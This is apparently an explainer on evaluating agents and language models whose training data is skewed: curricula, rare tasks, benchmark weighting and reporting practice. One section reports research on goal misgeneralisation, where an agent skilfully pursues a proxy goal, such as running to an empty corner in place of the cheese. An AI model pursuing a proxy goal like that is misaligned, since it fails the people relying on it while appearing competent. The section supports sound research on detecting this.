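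The ranking of methods is less settled. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares curricula on four-legged robots. On five measures in one set of results, SFL scored higher on average than a mixed form of domain randomisation, and robust PLR scored lower. ACCEL's averages were higher than SFL's on all five, though the margins of error mostly overlap. SFL's advantage over ACCEL may therefore not extend to other environments.

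### Rare levels that reveal a wrongly learned goal

A low score on rare levels may mean that the agent lacks a skill, or that it is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, so the agent may learn the corner as a proxy goal. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy goal.

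Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments in which they could control how often the two goals conflict. They call levels where the goals conflict "distinguishing levels". These made up between 0.001% and 10% of the generated levels, with further runs at 0% and 100%. They tested agents on 256 levels from the generator of distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomisation needed |
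| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation did worse on the test. They still did well on ordinary levels, and they earned a high proxy score on the distinguishing levels, for example by running to the empty corner. The proxy score matters because an agent that was merely lost would have scored badly on both goals.

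The distinguishing levels were a small share of training, but there were still many of them. If each training round used 256 new mazes, as the published settings suggest, an agent in Cheese in the Corner would have trained on about 1.6 million mazes. When 1% of the mazes came from the distinguishing generator, that would be about 16,000, and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

Ordinary training can leave an agent following a proxy goal because doing so loses very little return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share ε of the training levels are distinguishing levels, where following the proxy differs from pursuing the true goal. An agent that always follows the proxy can lose at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average training return is within ε of the best possible. If ε is 1%, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training, yet it could lose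 nearly everything on the test.

An agent that minimises its worst-case regret can't ignore any level, however rare. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution over the same levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. When some conditions are hidden, such as invisible ice, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

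In practice, regret-based curricula usually chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. In Cheese in the Corner, all the curricula tested learned the intended goal when 1% of generated levels were distinguishing, while domain randomisation needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret, calculated by solving each maze, stayed robust in all three environments even at 0.001%. Training longer with domain randomisation did not fully substitute for a curriculum. In Cheese on a Dish, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation still did not match what most of the curricula achieved in 200 million.

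The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated the best possible return from the highest return so far. Agents rarely earn a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the curriculum passed over the levels that mattered. This fits Rutherford and colleagues' criticism of regret estimates, but their learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, would not necessarily do better. An agent that always ran to the corner would have a success rate of zero wherever the cheese was out of its way, so the learnability score would also be zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list learnability among the approaches not yet studied for this problem.

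These results come from small grid worlds with a correct reward on every rare level, which a designer may not be able to provide in practice. The test set also contains some unsolvable levels, so the highest realistic score is that of agents trained only on distinguishing levels. Most importantly, the researchers knew the proxy goal before they built the test. The curricula didn't need that information, but if 1% of levels could expose the proxy, a random sample of 256 would have contained only two or three of them.

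An evaluator who suspects that an agent relies on a particular proxy can vary one feature at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fixed the walls and the mouse's starting position, then tested agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with the more advanced curricula generally succeeded with the cheese in more positions, but some agents did badly at certain positions despite doing well elsewhere in the maze.

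## Evaluating language models when the training distribution is unknown

An evaluator who controls a simulator can count how often each task appeared in training. An outside evaluator of a commercial language model usually can't, because developers seldom publish their largest models' training text. A small problem for which we can calculate the frequencies is a useful place to start.

### Greatest common divisors

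The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 8 and 12 it is 4. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small transformers to read two numbers of up to a million as strings of digits and output their GCD. For two random numbers, the probability that the GCD equals k is about

P(k) = 6 / (π²k²)

which is a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 2. A GCD of 1 comes up in 61% of pairs, a GCD of 2 in 15%, and a GCD of 100 in about one pair in 16,000.

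Charton scored each model on two sets of 100,000 pairs of numbers. For the natural test he drew both numbers at random, so small GCDs dominate. For the balanced test he generated about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. With numbers written in base 10, the best model scored 84.7% on the natural test but got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right on the balanced test. In base 420, the figures were 96.8% and 38. In base 211, they were 61.3% and 1, about what a program that always answered 1 would score.

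Counting GCDs works as a score because each of these models gave the same answer to almost every pair with the same GCD. In base 10, a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by 2, 4, 5 and some of their products, and all 13 GCDs the model learned are divisors of this kind. For any other GCD, the model answered with the largest of the 13 that divides it, so it gave 5 for a GCD of 15 and 1 for a GCD of 7. P(k) adds up to 84.3% over the 13 GCDs, so they account for nearly all of the natural score.

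Charton then changed the training distribution and kept both tests the same. Log-uniform training numbers include as many with one digit as with six. When the GCDs are log-uniform, a GCD of k has probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k², which lowers the Zipf exponent from 2 to 1.

| Training pairs (base 10) | Natural test | GCDs correct out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 84.7% | 13 |
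| Log-uniform numbers | 97.6% | 48 |
| Log-uniform numbers and GCDs | 94.3% | 65 |
| Every GCD equally likely | 81%, 6%, 4% | 14, 14, 15 |

The first three rows show the best of several runs, and the last shows one run at three successive checkpoints. The second row scores higher than the third on the natural test but lower on the balanced test. In base 2, making the GCDs log-uniform lowered the balanced count from 25 to 17 and the natural score from 94.4% to 16.5%. The natural score fell because the model saw too few pairs with a GCD of 1 to learn that case.

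The results in the last row look erratic because the base-10 model couldn't tell GCDs of 1, 3, 7, 9 and so on apart and gave them all the same answer. Under natural training, the best single answer is 1, the most common GCD in the group. When every GCD is equally likely, no answer is better than another, and the model's main answer changed from 1 to 19 to 73 between checkpoints. Each of those answers is right for exactly one GCD, so the balanced count barely moved. The natural score fell because 61% of pairs have a GCD of 1, and the model got most of them wrong once its main answer was no longer 1.

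With longer training in base 1000, a model trained on equally likely GCDs got 95 of the 100 right. It did worst on GCDs of 1, 2 and 3, which it got right 43%, 74% and 85% of the time. Even if it got every other GCD right, its score on naturally distributed GCDs would be about 60%, slightly worse than always answering 1.

### Estimating how often a model met a task

No formula gives the frequency of a fact or a task in web text, so evaluators use proxies. The most direct is to count documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) searched pre-training data (the general text a model learns from first) for documents that mention the same entities as a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the number of such documents, in models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the paper presents evidence that the link is causal. But counting requires access to the training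 text.

Popularity can be measured from public statistics alone. PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, uses Wikipedia page views, as do most of the similar datasets listed in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026). Page views measure what people look up rather than what they write about, so they are a rough guide both to what people ask language models and to what the models were trained on.

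A third proxy is the probability of the text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models trained to guess the next word would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity. It also predicted that they would be sensitive to the probability of the correct answer as text, and less sensitive to that of the input. A shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one k places later in the alphabet, is a convenient test because shifting by 10 is no more complicated than shifting by 13. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on the others.

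Models that write out long reasoning before answering depend less on frequency. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on rare variants of common tasks. Frequency still affected o1's accuracy on harder tasks and how much text it produced before answering. An evaluator who records only accuracy on easy tasks could miss both effects.

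The proxies don't agree. Braslavski and colleagues compared page views on the English and Chinese Wikipedias and found correlations of 0.62 for rivers, 0.60 for car models and 0.16 for natural disasters. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) tested several document counts on OLMo 3, a model with public training data. It compared them with how well a linear formula could read a relation, such as a country's capital, from the model's internal state, which is not the same as accuracy. The number of documents naming the subject had a correlation of 0.14 with this measure, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was 0.57 for the number naming the object and 0.46 for the number naming both.

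Tasks are harder to count than names, because people can word the same task in many ways. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) estimates the frequency of two simple number tasks by searching a public corpus for fixed wordings, such as a sum written with a plus sign and an equals sign, and treats the result as a lower bound.

Errors in a proxy usually hide part of the effect. Suppose an evaluator divides questions into equal groups of common and rare ones, and a fraction e of each group belongs in the other. If the errors are unrelated to success, then

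measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

With 20% of each group in the wrong place, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 12.

### Rare facts in recent models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) examines whether a wrong answer about a rare fact means that the model never stored it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without outside tools. To check storage, they gave the model the original passage up to just before the answer. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage, and counted a fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

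The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro. The last row adds the reported gains from extended reasoning to the row above.

| | Most-viewed 20% of pages | Least-viewed 20% | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Stored facts recalled, no extended reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Stored facts recalled, extended reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

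Extended reasoning nearly halves the gap in points between popular and rare facts, but it raises the ratio of their failure rates. The model fails on rare facts 2.4 times as often as on popular ones without extended reasoning, and about four times as often with it, because failures on popular facts nearly disappear.

The 2022 study of document counts estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that storage is no longer the main obstacle, at least for facts with a Wikipedia page. A low score on rare facts may therefore reflect how the evaluator asked more than what the model learned.

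Braslavski and colleagues tested longer answers. They asked GPT-5 and two small models to write about 3,000 rivers, disasters and cars, and an automatic checker marked each statement as supported by Wikipedia or not. They divided each topic into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the topic's page views. For rivers, the head contains only 81 of about 41,000. Because the three parts have equal page views, the unweighted mean of their scores approximates a score weighted by page views. Comparing that mean with the score on their own mix of entities, which is mostly tail, shows how the weighting changes the score.

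| Model and topic | Weighted by page views | The dataset's own mix | Tail only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, rivers | 62% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5, disasters | 79% | 66% | 63% |
| GPT-5, cars | 71% | 67% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, rivers | 42% | 31% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, disasters | 62% | 46% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B, cars | 44% | 38% | 32% |

Changing the weights lowers GPT-5's score by 4 to 13 points and the small Llama model's by 6 to 16. Some of this drop comes from the checker, because rare rivers tend to have short pages that may not include the facts needed to support a true statement. When the checker could also use the results of a Wikipedia search, GPT-5's gap between head and tail shrank from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars.

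River lengths provide a check that doesn't depend on judging statements. The small Llama model's average error was 7% for the most popular rivers, 11% for the middle group and 63% for the least popular. GPT-5's errors were 10%, 4% and 17%. The effect of rarity is clear in the small model and much weaker in GPT-5.

Evidence on search tools is thinner. In work from 2022, retrieval, in which a program fetches relevant documents for the model, reduced the dependence on document counts. However, *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that retrieval programs are worse at finding material about rare entities. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, web search lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 11.8 points, while extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's by 6.3. The riddles aren't sorted by frequency, so these figures don't show whether search narrows the gap between common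 and rare items. To find out, an evaluator would need to test both kinds of item with search on and off.

Rare items can also separate models that score similarly on common ones. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that the difference between the best and worst language models was up to 3.8 times as large on the rarest words as on the most frequent.

### Agent benchmarks and real work

For agents that do office or programming work, people usually care about task weights that reflect real use. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks with US employment. They had a language model assign a sample of the tasks to occupations in a government database, and people who checked 90 of the assignments agreed with about nine in ten.

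The benchmarks focus heavily on computing and mathematics, which make up 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks as digital. They attribute the imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to state and check.

A made-up example shows what this can do to a headline score. Suppose 60% of a benchmark's tasks are in computing, and an agent succeeds on 70% of those and 30% of the rest. Its score is 54%. With computing weighted at 7.6%, the score falls to 33%. The change is the difference in weight multiplied by the difference in success:

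(0.60 − 0.076) × (70 − 30) = 21 points

Programmers may account for a much larger share of agent requests than of employment, however. If computing made up 30% of requests, the same agent would score 42%. Weighting by total pay instead of headcount would give another score.

Reweighting can't supply results for work that no task covers. If a share u of real use has no tasks, and the agent scores S on the rest, its overall score could be anywhere from (1 − u)S to (1 − u)S + u. With S at 33% and 20% of use uncovered, that is 26% to 46%. Fields with few tasks are nearly as much of a problem. Wang and colleagues' sample from all 43 benchmarks has only about 58 legal examples, so the standard error for legal work alone could be more than six points. The tasks within a field may also be simpler than the real work, and changing the weights between fields wouldn't fix that. METR's family weights,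 for instance, limit the influence of similar tasks but don't make its suite match anyone's workload.

*JobBench* (2026) targets work that people want to delegate. Its 130 tasks, across 35 occupations, are based on a survey of more than 1,500 workers about which duties they would like to hand over. The best of 36 agent configurations, using Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9%. A gap between this score and one on economically valuable work would reflect differences in tasks and grading as well as in weights.

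Taking tasks from real requests doesn't guarantee a realistic mix either. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such tasks keep the real content, but that their coverage depends on the data source and how the designers filter it. A filter that keeps only requests with a checkable answer would bring back much of the bias towards programming.

### Post-training adds a second distribution

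Counts from web text describe only the first stage of training. Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers and use reinforcement learning to reward good ones, usually without disclosing which tasks they used or how often. The model may have practised a task thousands of times in this later training even if the task hardly appears on the web, so using document counts could lead evaluators to misclassify it as rare.

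*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) varied how the combinations of skills in fine-tuning related to those in reinforcement learning. This relationship had a negligible effect on performance on combinations the models had seen and a substantial effect on those they hadn't. Two models could therefore score nearly the same on familiar tasks but differ considerably on new ones because of a training choice that an outsider can't see.

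Open models let researchers examine the data from every training stage. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) matched phrases in OLMo 2's answers to moral questions with text in its training data. Most matches came from pre-training, but answers in languages other than English had a larger share of matches from later stages. The paper cautions that this may reflect the style of the later data, which contains many worked explanations, rather than where the model acquired the knowledge. Either way, a count limited to pre-training text can miss relevant material, and the amount missed can differ between languages.

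### Whether skewed training data can help

Several results suggest that skewed training data can improve performance even on uniformly sampled tasks. Charton's experiment with log-uniform numbers is the clearest case. Training on a mixture with many more small numbers raised the base-10 model's natural score from 84.7% to 97.6% and its count of correct GCDs from 13 to 48, although both tests used uniformly drawn numbers. He suggests that models memorise the easy cases and build on them.

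*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) argues more generally that a model can learn facts in order of frequency when the data is skewed, but that uniform data provides no such order. In its experiments, loss (the error that training reduces) fell steadily with model size on skewed data. On uniform data, it stayed nearly flat until the model was large enough, then dropped sharply. The steady fall doesn't show that the model would do better on a uniform test, because a loss averaged over skewed data falls as soon as the model learns the common items.

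Repeating some training examples can also help. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) returned to the GCD problem with 50 million training pairs. Models that drew a quarter of their training examples from the same 50,000 pairs learned more GCDs than models that sampled all pairs equally, although the latter caught up with enough training. This skew changes how often individual examples appear rather than making some tasks rare.

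By contrast, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) supports uniform data. The researchers trained language models on text with a small share of synthetic questions comparing, for example, the areas of two countries. Models learned to compare earliest and most accurately when every country appeared about equally often in both the text and the questions. With skewed data, models at first tended to choose the more frequent country, and late in training they were still more accurate when that country was the right answer.

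*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the mix of training examples that maximises expected performance in use. As the number of examples grows, the best mix approaches a uniform one, whatever mix of situations arises in use. When examples are limited, the best mix can leave out rare situations altogether, because a few examples of each would be wasted. These conclusions depend on the paper's model of learning, but they show why a result from a short training run may not hold for a long one.

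Charton's experiments provide evidence for both views, depending on which quantity is skewed and which test is used. Skewing the training numbers towards small ones raised both scores, while skewing the GCDs the same way raised the natural score but limited the balanced one. In base 1000, training on log-uniform numbers and GCDs gave 97.9% on the natural test and 91 correct GCDs on the balanced test. Making every GCD equally likely, without the extra small numbers, eventually gave 95 correct GCDs but a natural score of at most about 60%.

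A balanced control is a model trained on equal amounts of everything. The same design might score higher on a uniform test if it were trained differently, so the loss measured against the control may be too small.

### Conclusions open to an outside evaluator

Someone who doesn't know a language model's training distribution can still measure how often the model succeeds on a stated list of tasks, and that result holds whatever the training data was. They can also weight the tasks by expected use. They can't calculate a training-distribution score, or an upper bound on how far it could differ from the uniform score, because both require the training probabilities.

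Calling a task held-out is just as risky. Even if a search of public text finds no copy of a question, the model may have trained on a paraphrase, a copy in a private dataset, or a similar exercise in post-training. An outsider also can't use the method described earlier to forecast rare failures in deployment from a test set without knowing that the test queries resemble those in deployment.

If a model does worse on items with few page views, its success correlates with popularity, but rare items may also be harder, more ambiguous or more difficult to grade. For instance, Braslavski and colleagues found that more than 3,000 of the rivers in their collection shared a name with another. Comparing variants of equal difficulty, such as different cipher shifts, gives better evidence because it rules out difficulty, the most obvious alternative explanation.

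Finding no gap is even weaker evidence. The proxy may be too noisy to show one, extended reasoning may have made up for weak recall, or post-training may have covered the rare items. An evaluator can check a proxy against actual counts from an open model's training data, then apply it to a closed model, but this assumes the two models learned from similar text.

Showing that rarity causes the failures requires an experiment on training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* inserted invented tasks into a public corpus at rates similar to those of natural tasks. Because no other text contained the invented tasks, their frequencies were known. Only someone able to train the model can do this. For a closed model, the nearest substitute would be for the developer to release counts of each type of task at each stage of training. Outsiders could then calculate an approximate training-distribution score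 without seeing the data.

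## Which generalisation claims each score supports, and what to report

Even with a complete training log, a test supports claims only about the kinds of task it contains. The possible claims fall in a rough order, from performance on the training mix to performance on tasks the agent was not trained on.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent succeeds on its training mix | A training-distribution score |
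| It is competent across all the tasks it trained on | A uniform score, with results for each task |
| It is competent on rare trained tasks | A rare-only score, with counts showing how rare the tasks were |
| It can combine familiar parts in new ways | A test on combinations that never came up in training, plus a check that the agent can handle each part |
| It can do held-out tasks | A test on tasks missing from the training log, drawn from a stated population |

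One set of per-task results is enough to check the first three claims. The last two need tasks the agent hasn't practised.

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. A perfect uniform score guarantees perfect training-distribution and rare-only scores, but an agent with a uniform score of 90% on ten tasks may still fail completely on the task that was most common in training. An agent may also do well on easy held-out tasks and badly on a hard task that was rare in training.

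### High and low scores on practised tasks

Chan and colleagues point out that an agent can succeed in Zipf's Gridworld by memorising the sequence of actions that leads to each object, because the layouts are fixed. An agent that had memorised all 400 routes would score 100% on all three tests but could still fail on a 21st map. Practising many levels equally often may not prepare an agent for new levels either. Chan and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which agents needed tens of thousands of equally likely training levels to perform as well on new levels as on practised ones.

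A low uniform score is just as poor a guide to whether an agent can generalise. Suppose an agent learns ten tasks, training on one task doesn't help with any other, and its success rate on each task is n/(n + 100) after n episodes of that task. If training follows a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 2, the agent's uniform score is 29% after 1,000 episodes in total and 95% after 100,000, but in both cases it would score zero on an untrained eleventh task.

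The 29% score is low because the agent had too little practice on most of the tasks, and more training is enough to raise it. A balanced control, with the first 1,000 episodes spread equally over the ten tasks, would have scored 50%. The 95% score reflects plenty of practice and no ability to generalise.

### New combinations and new tasks

In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing the agent with both at 0.5 gives a new combination of familiar values, which they call combinatorial interpolation. Testing it with friction at 0.2 goes outside the training range, which is extrapolation.

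They also rank such tests by likely difficulty. Values between familiar ones on a scale, such as friction, are probably the easiest. New combinations involving unordered features, such as colour, come next, followed by values beyond the end of a scale. Entirely new values of unordered features, such as an unknown type of object, are the hardest. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to cope with these unless the agent has some prior knowledge or can adapt during the test. For example, if a robot has never heard the word "stapler", nothing in its training connects the word to the object. A single average over all held-out tasks would mix failures like this with failures on tasks the agent had a fair chance of solving.

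Whether a task is new can depend on whether tasks are defined by object alone or by object and map together. A familiar object on a map where it never appeared in training is a held-out task only under the second definition. The uniform score for the Playroom's putting task mixes objects the agent had practised putting with objects it had only lifted. Separate scores would have supported separate claims about how well the agent puts practised objects and how well it generalises putting to the others.

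Anyone claiming that an agent generalises to held-out tasks also has to say where those tasks came from. The standard test in Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, is to train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on the generator's full range. Other researchers train on the full range and keep back a few random seeds for testing. Kirk and colleagues consider that a weak test of generalisation that does little more than rule out memorising, but they still want it to become the minimum standard for reinforcement learning. Success on it supports a claim about new levels from the same generator, but not about levels a person might design.

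### Whether uniform testing is "out of distribution"

Researchers use "out of distribution" in conflicting ways. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) present the GenBench taxonomy, which classifies tests of language models by how the test data differs from the training data. Writing x for an input and y for the correct output, they define covariate shift as a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same, and they count it as out of distribution. Uniform testing on trained tasks fits this definition because it changes how often each instruction comes up but not which object is the right one to lift.

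The formal definition in Kirk and colleagues' survey leads to the opposite answer. The training and test sets are subsets of one collection of levels with one set of probabilities, which are rescaled within each subset to add up to 1. If the two subsets contain the same levels, they also have the same probabilities, so the gap between training and test scores is always zero. IMPALA's 35-point drop on the same 50 Playroom objects doesn't fit this definition, although it fits the survey's looser description of training and testing on different distributions over one collection.

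The term "subpopulation shift", from the *WILDS* benchmark, avoids this ambiguity.

### Whether reporting guidelines ask for the sampling distribution

Kirk and colleagues say that an evaluation protocol specifies the training and test sets, any restrictions on sampling during training, and the amount of training allowed. A skewed training mix could count as a restriction on sampling, but they don't explicitly ask for each task's probability.

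Hupkes and colleagues provide a card on which authors record the motivation for a test, the type of generalisation, the type and source of the shift, and the stages of training or testing between which the shift occurs. An author could mark "covariate" on the card without saying whether the most common task made up 10% of training or 80%. Hupkes and colleagues do object to "assumed shift", where a paper claims to test generalisation but never examines how its test data relate to its training data. They reviewed 449 papers and found that the share of such cases had been rising, which they attribute mainly to very large training datasets that are often private.

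More recent advice concentrates on validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get. The researchers recommend random or stratified sampling, so that the items represent the whole range of tasks. This does not settle how to weight the tasks, because a sample can favour those that people request most or give every task equal weight. The researchers also recommend checking whether a model may have seen the test items or similar material in training, but they do not recommend checking how often it practised each kind of task.

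In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist for agent benchmarks that covers whether success at the task requires the intended ability, whether the grading detects success correctly, and how the designers report results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found reporting shortcomings in all ten. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) fills in the checklist for its own benchmark. Under reporting, it lists the release of code and data, an account of how the benchmark was built and its limits, the variation between runs, and comparisons with baselines. These are useful, but a reader couldn't calculate a training-distribution score from them.

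### A reporting procedure

An evaluator who knows the training frequencies can report the results in this order:

1. List the tasks and say what counts as one. Mark any that are held out or are new combinations of practised parts.
2. Give the number of training episodes for each task, taken from the logs. If the counts are unknown, say so and name any proxy.
3. State the test weights, explain why they suit the claim, and identify the main score.
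4. Give the success rate for each task.
5. Give the training-distribution, uniform and rare-only scores together. Keep results on new combinations and held-out tasks out of these averages.
6. Give the balanced control's scores under the same weights, and say how much training it had.
7. Give the chance level for each test, along with the score of an agent that does nothing.
8. Give the numbers of tasks, episodes per task and training runs, and say which of them the error bars allow to vary.
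9. Say which data the developers used for tuning and how many settings they tried.

The training counts and per-task results are the most useful items to report, because a reader can use them to calculate all three scores or apply different weights. For 40 tasks, they come to 80 numbers, which fit in a short appendix.

An agent that does nothing can score high. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the tasks in τ-bench-Airline, a simulated customer service test, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts an empty reply to them as a success. If the idle agent passes only those tasks, its score equals their total weight in the average. Giving them 10% of the weight would lower its score from 38% to 10%, so an idle-agent baseline has to use the same task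 weights as the score it is compared with.

Chan and colleagues describe performance on rare situations as barely above chance in many cases, but their main results tables don't give chance levels. Chance is 33% for rare objects in the lifting task, so V-MPO's 40% is fairly close to it and IMPALA's 59% is well above it. In the putting task, where chance is one in six, V-MPO scored 0%. This suggests that the agent rarely put anything anywhere, which is a different problem from confusing rare objects.

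### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph reports results for Fetcher, an invented agent. Its training frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 2.

> Fetcher, a simulated warehouse robot, learned to collect 40 objects, each counted as one task. According to the training log, the eight most common objects made up 94% of episodes and the eight rarest 0.4%. The developers chose the main score before training began. It weights all 40 objects equally because customers may order any of them. Fetcher's main score was 74%, averaged over five training runs (range 71% to 76%). It scored 97% when objects were weighted by their share of training episodes (96% to 98%) and 45% on the eight rarest objects (38% to 51%). A control with the same design and the same total number of training episodes, divided equally among the objects, scored 88%, 90% and 86% on these three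 measures. Picking at random from the four objects in the room would score 25%. Each run had 200 test episodes per object, and the other three objects in the room were drawn uniformly in both training and testing. The developers tried 20 settings for each design, using a separate set of 40 objects. The appendix gives the training count and success rate for every object. Fetcher had practised all 40 objects, so these results don't show how it would handle new ones.

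A misleading version could be entirely accurate:

> Fetcher learned to collect 40 different objects and succeeds 97% of the time.

Fetcher would still score 92% with training weights if it succeeded 98% of the time on the eight most common objects and never on the other 32. But many readers would conclude from the sentence that Fetcher can reliably collect nearly all 40 objects. Mentioning the 40 objects makes the sentence more misleading, because it suggests that each object contributed equally to the score.

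Another version uses the right number with the wrong description:

> In out-of-distribution tests, Fetcher succeeded 74% of the time, which shows that it can generalise well beyond its training.

Hupkes and colleagues' definition would allow the first half of this sentence. The second half doesn't follow, because Fetcher had practised every object in the test. The term "out-of-distribution" could also mislead a critic into taking the fall from 97% to 74% as a failure to generalise. The control scored 88% on the same test after the same total amount of training, so much of the shortfall comes from dividing practice unevenly among the objects. Replacing "out-of-distribution" with "with equal weights on the 40 trained objects" would correct both impressions.

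### What a reader can recover from a single average

Many papers report only one average and omit how the tasks were weighted. In reinforcement learning, the safest assumption is usually that the tasks were sampled from the training distribution, since researchers normally test agents that way. If the environment's code is public, it may include the sampling probabilities.

A reader who knows the probabilities can work out how far the other scores could differ. Suppose a paper gave only Fetcher's 97% and the Zipfian distribution. The uniform score is lowest if all the failures fall on the rarest objects. An agent could fail every attempt at the 26 rarest objects, and most attempts at the next rarest, before its training-distribution score fell to 97%. Its uniform score would be 33%. If all the failures fell on the most common object instead, the uniform score would be 99.9%. The published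 figure is therefore consistent with almost any uniform score above 33%, and with any rare-only score.

A quick check is possible for any group of tasks. If the reported score is S and the group makes up a share w of its weight, then

failure rate within the group ≤ (1 − S) / w

An agent with a uniform score of 95% must score at least 75% on the rarest fifth of the tasks, because even if all its failures are in that fifth, its failure rate there is 5% divided by 20%, or 25%. An agent with a uniform score of 80% or less could fail on all of those tasks. The rarest eight objects have only 0.4% of the weight in Fetcher's training-distribution score, so Fetcher could fail every time on all eight and still get that score.

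If a paper gives neither the weights nor the code, its average describes performance on that test's mix of tasks and can't be converted into an average over a different mix. The most useful thing to request from the researchers is a table of results by task, which they must already have if they logged each episode's task.

### Selective quotation

Publishing three scores lets a developer choose which one to advertise, and Fetcher's developer would naturally choose the 97%. It also makes a false positive more likely. If a new training method made no difference and the three scores were independent, there would be a 14% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant change at the 5% level. The chance is lower when the scores come from the same episodes, but it is still above 5%.

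Naming the main score before training deals with most of this. The developer puts that score first in the abstract and any announcement, bases the main comparison on it, and presents the other two as supporting detail. Quoting only the 97% would then clearly depart from the plan. This works only if the plan is public or has a reliable date, and it doesn't stop a developer from naming the most flattering score in advance. But critics can dispute the stated reason for the weights. For example, a company that expects orders for all 40 objects would struggle to justify using weights from the training distribution.

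Later versions of an agent need extra care, because the developer already knows which score tends to look best. Keeping the same main score across versions avoids the temptation to switch to that one. If a change in intended use requires new weights, the developer can report both the old and the new main score for one version, so that readers can see how much of any improvement came from the change in weights. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) similarly calls for a new audit of a benchmark whenever its scoring rule changes.

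Kirk and colleagues argue against relying on a single number. They recommend reporting several test sets that cover different types of generalisation and comparing methods on a radar plot, with one axis for each set. This suits a reader choosing an agent for a particular job, who may care about only one axis. A developer can still quote only the test set on which its agent scores best. Publishing a single score wouldn't prevent this kind of selection either, because the developer could choose the score before anyone else saw the results. A report can use a radar plot and also have a main score named in advance.
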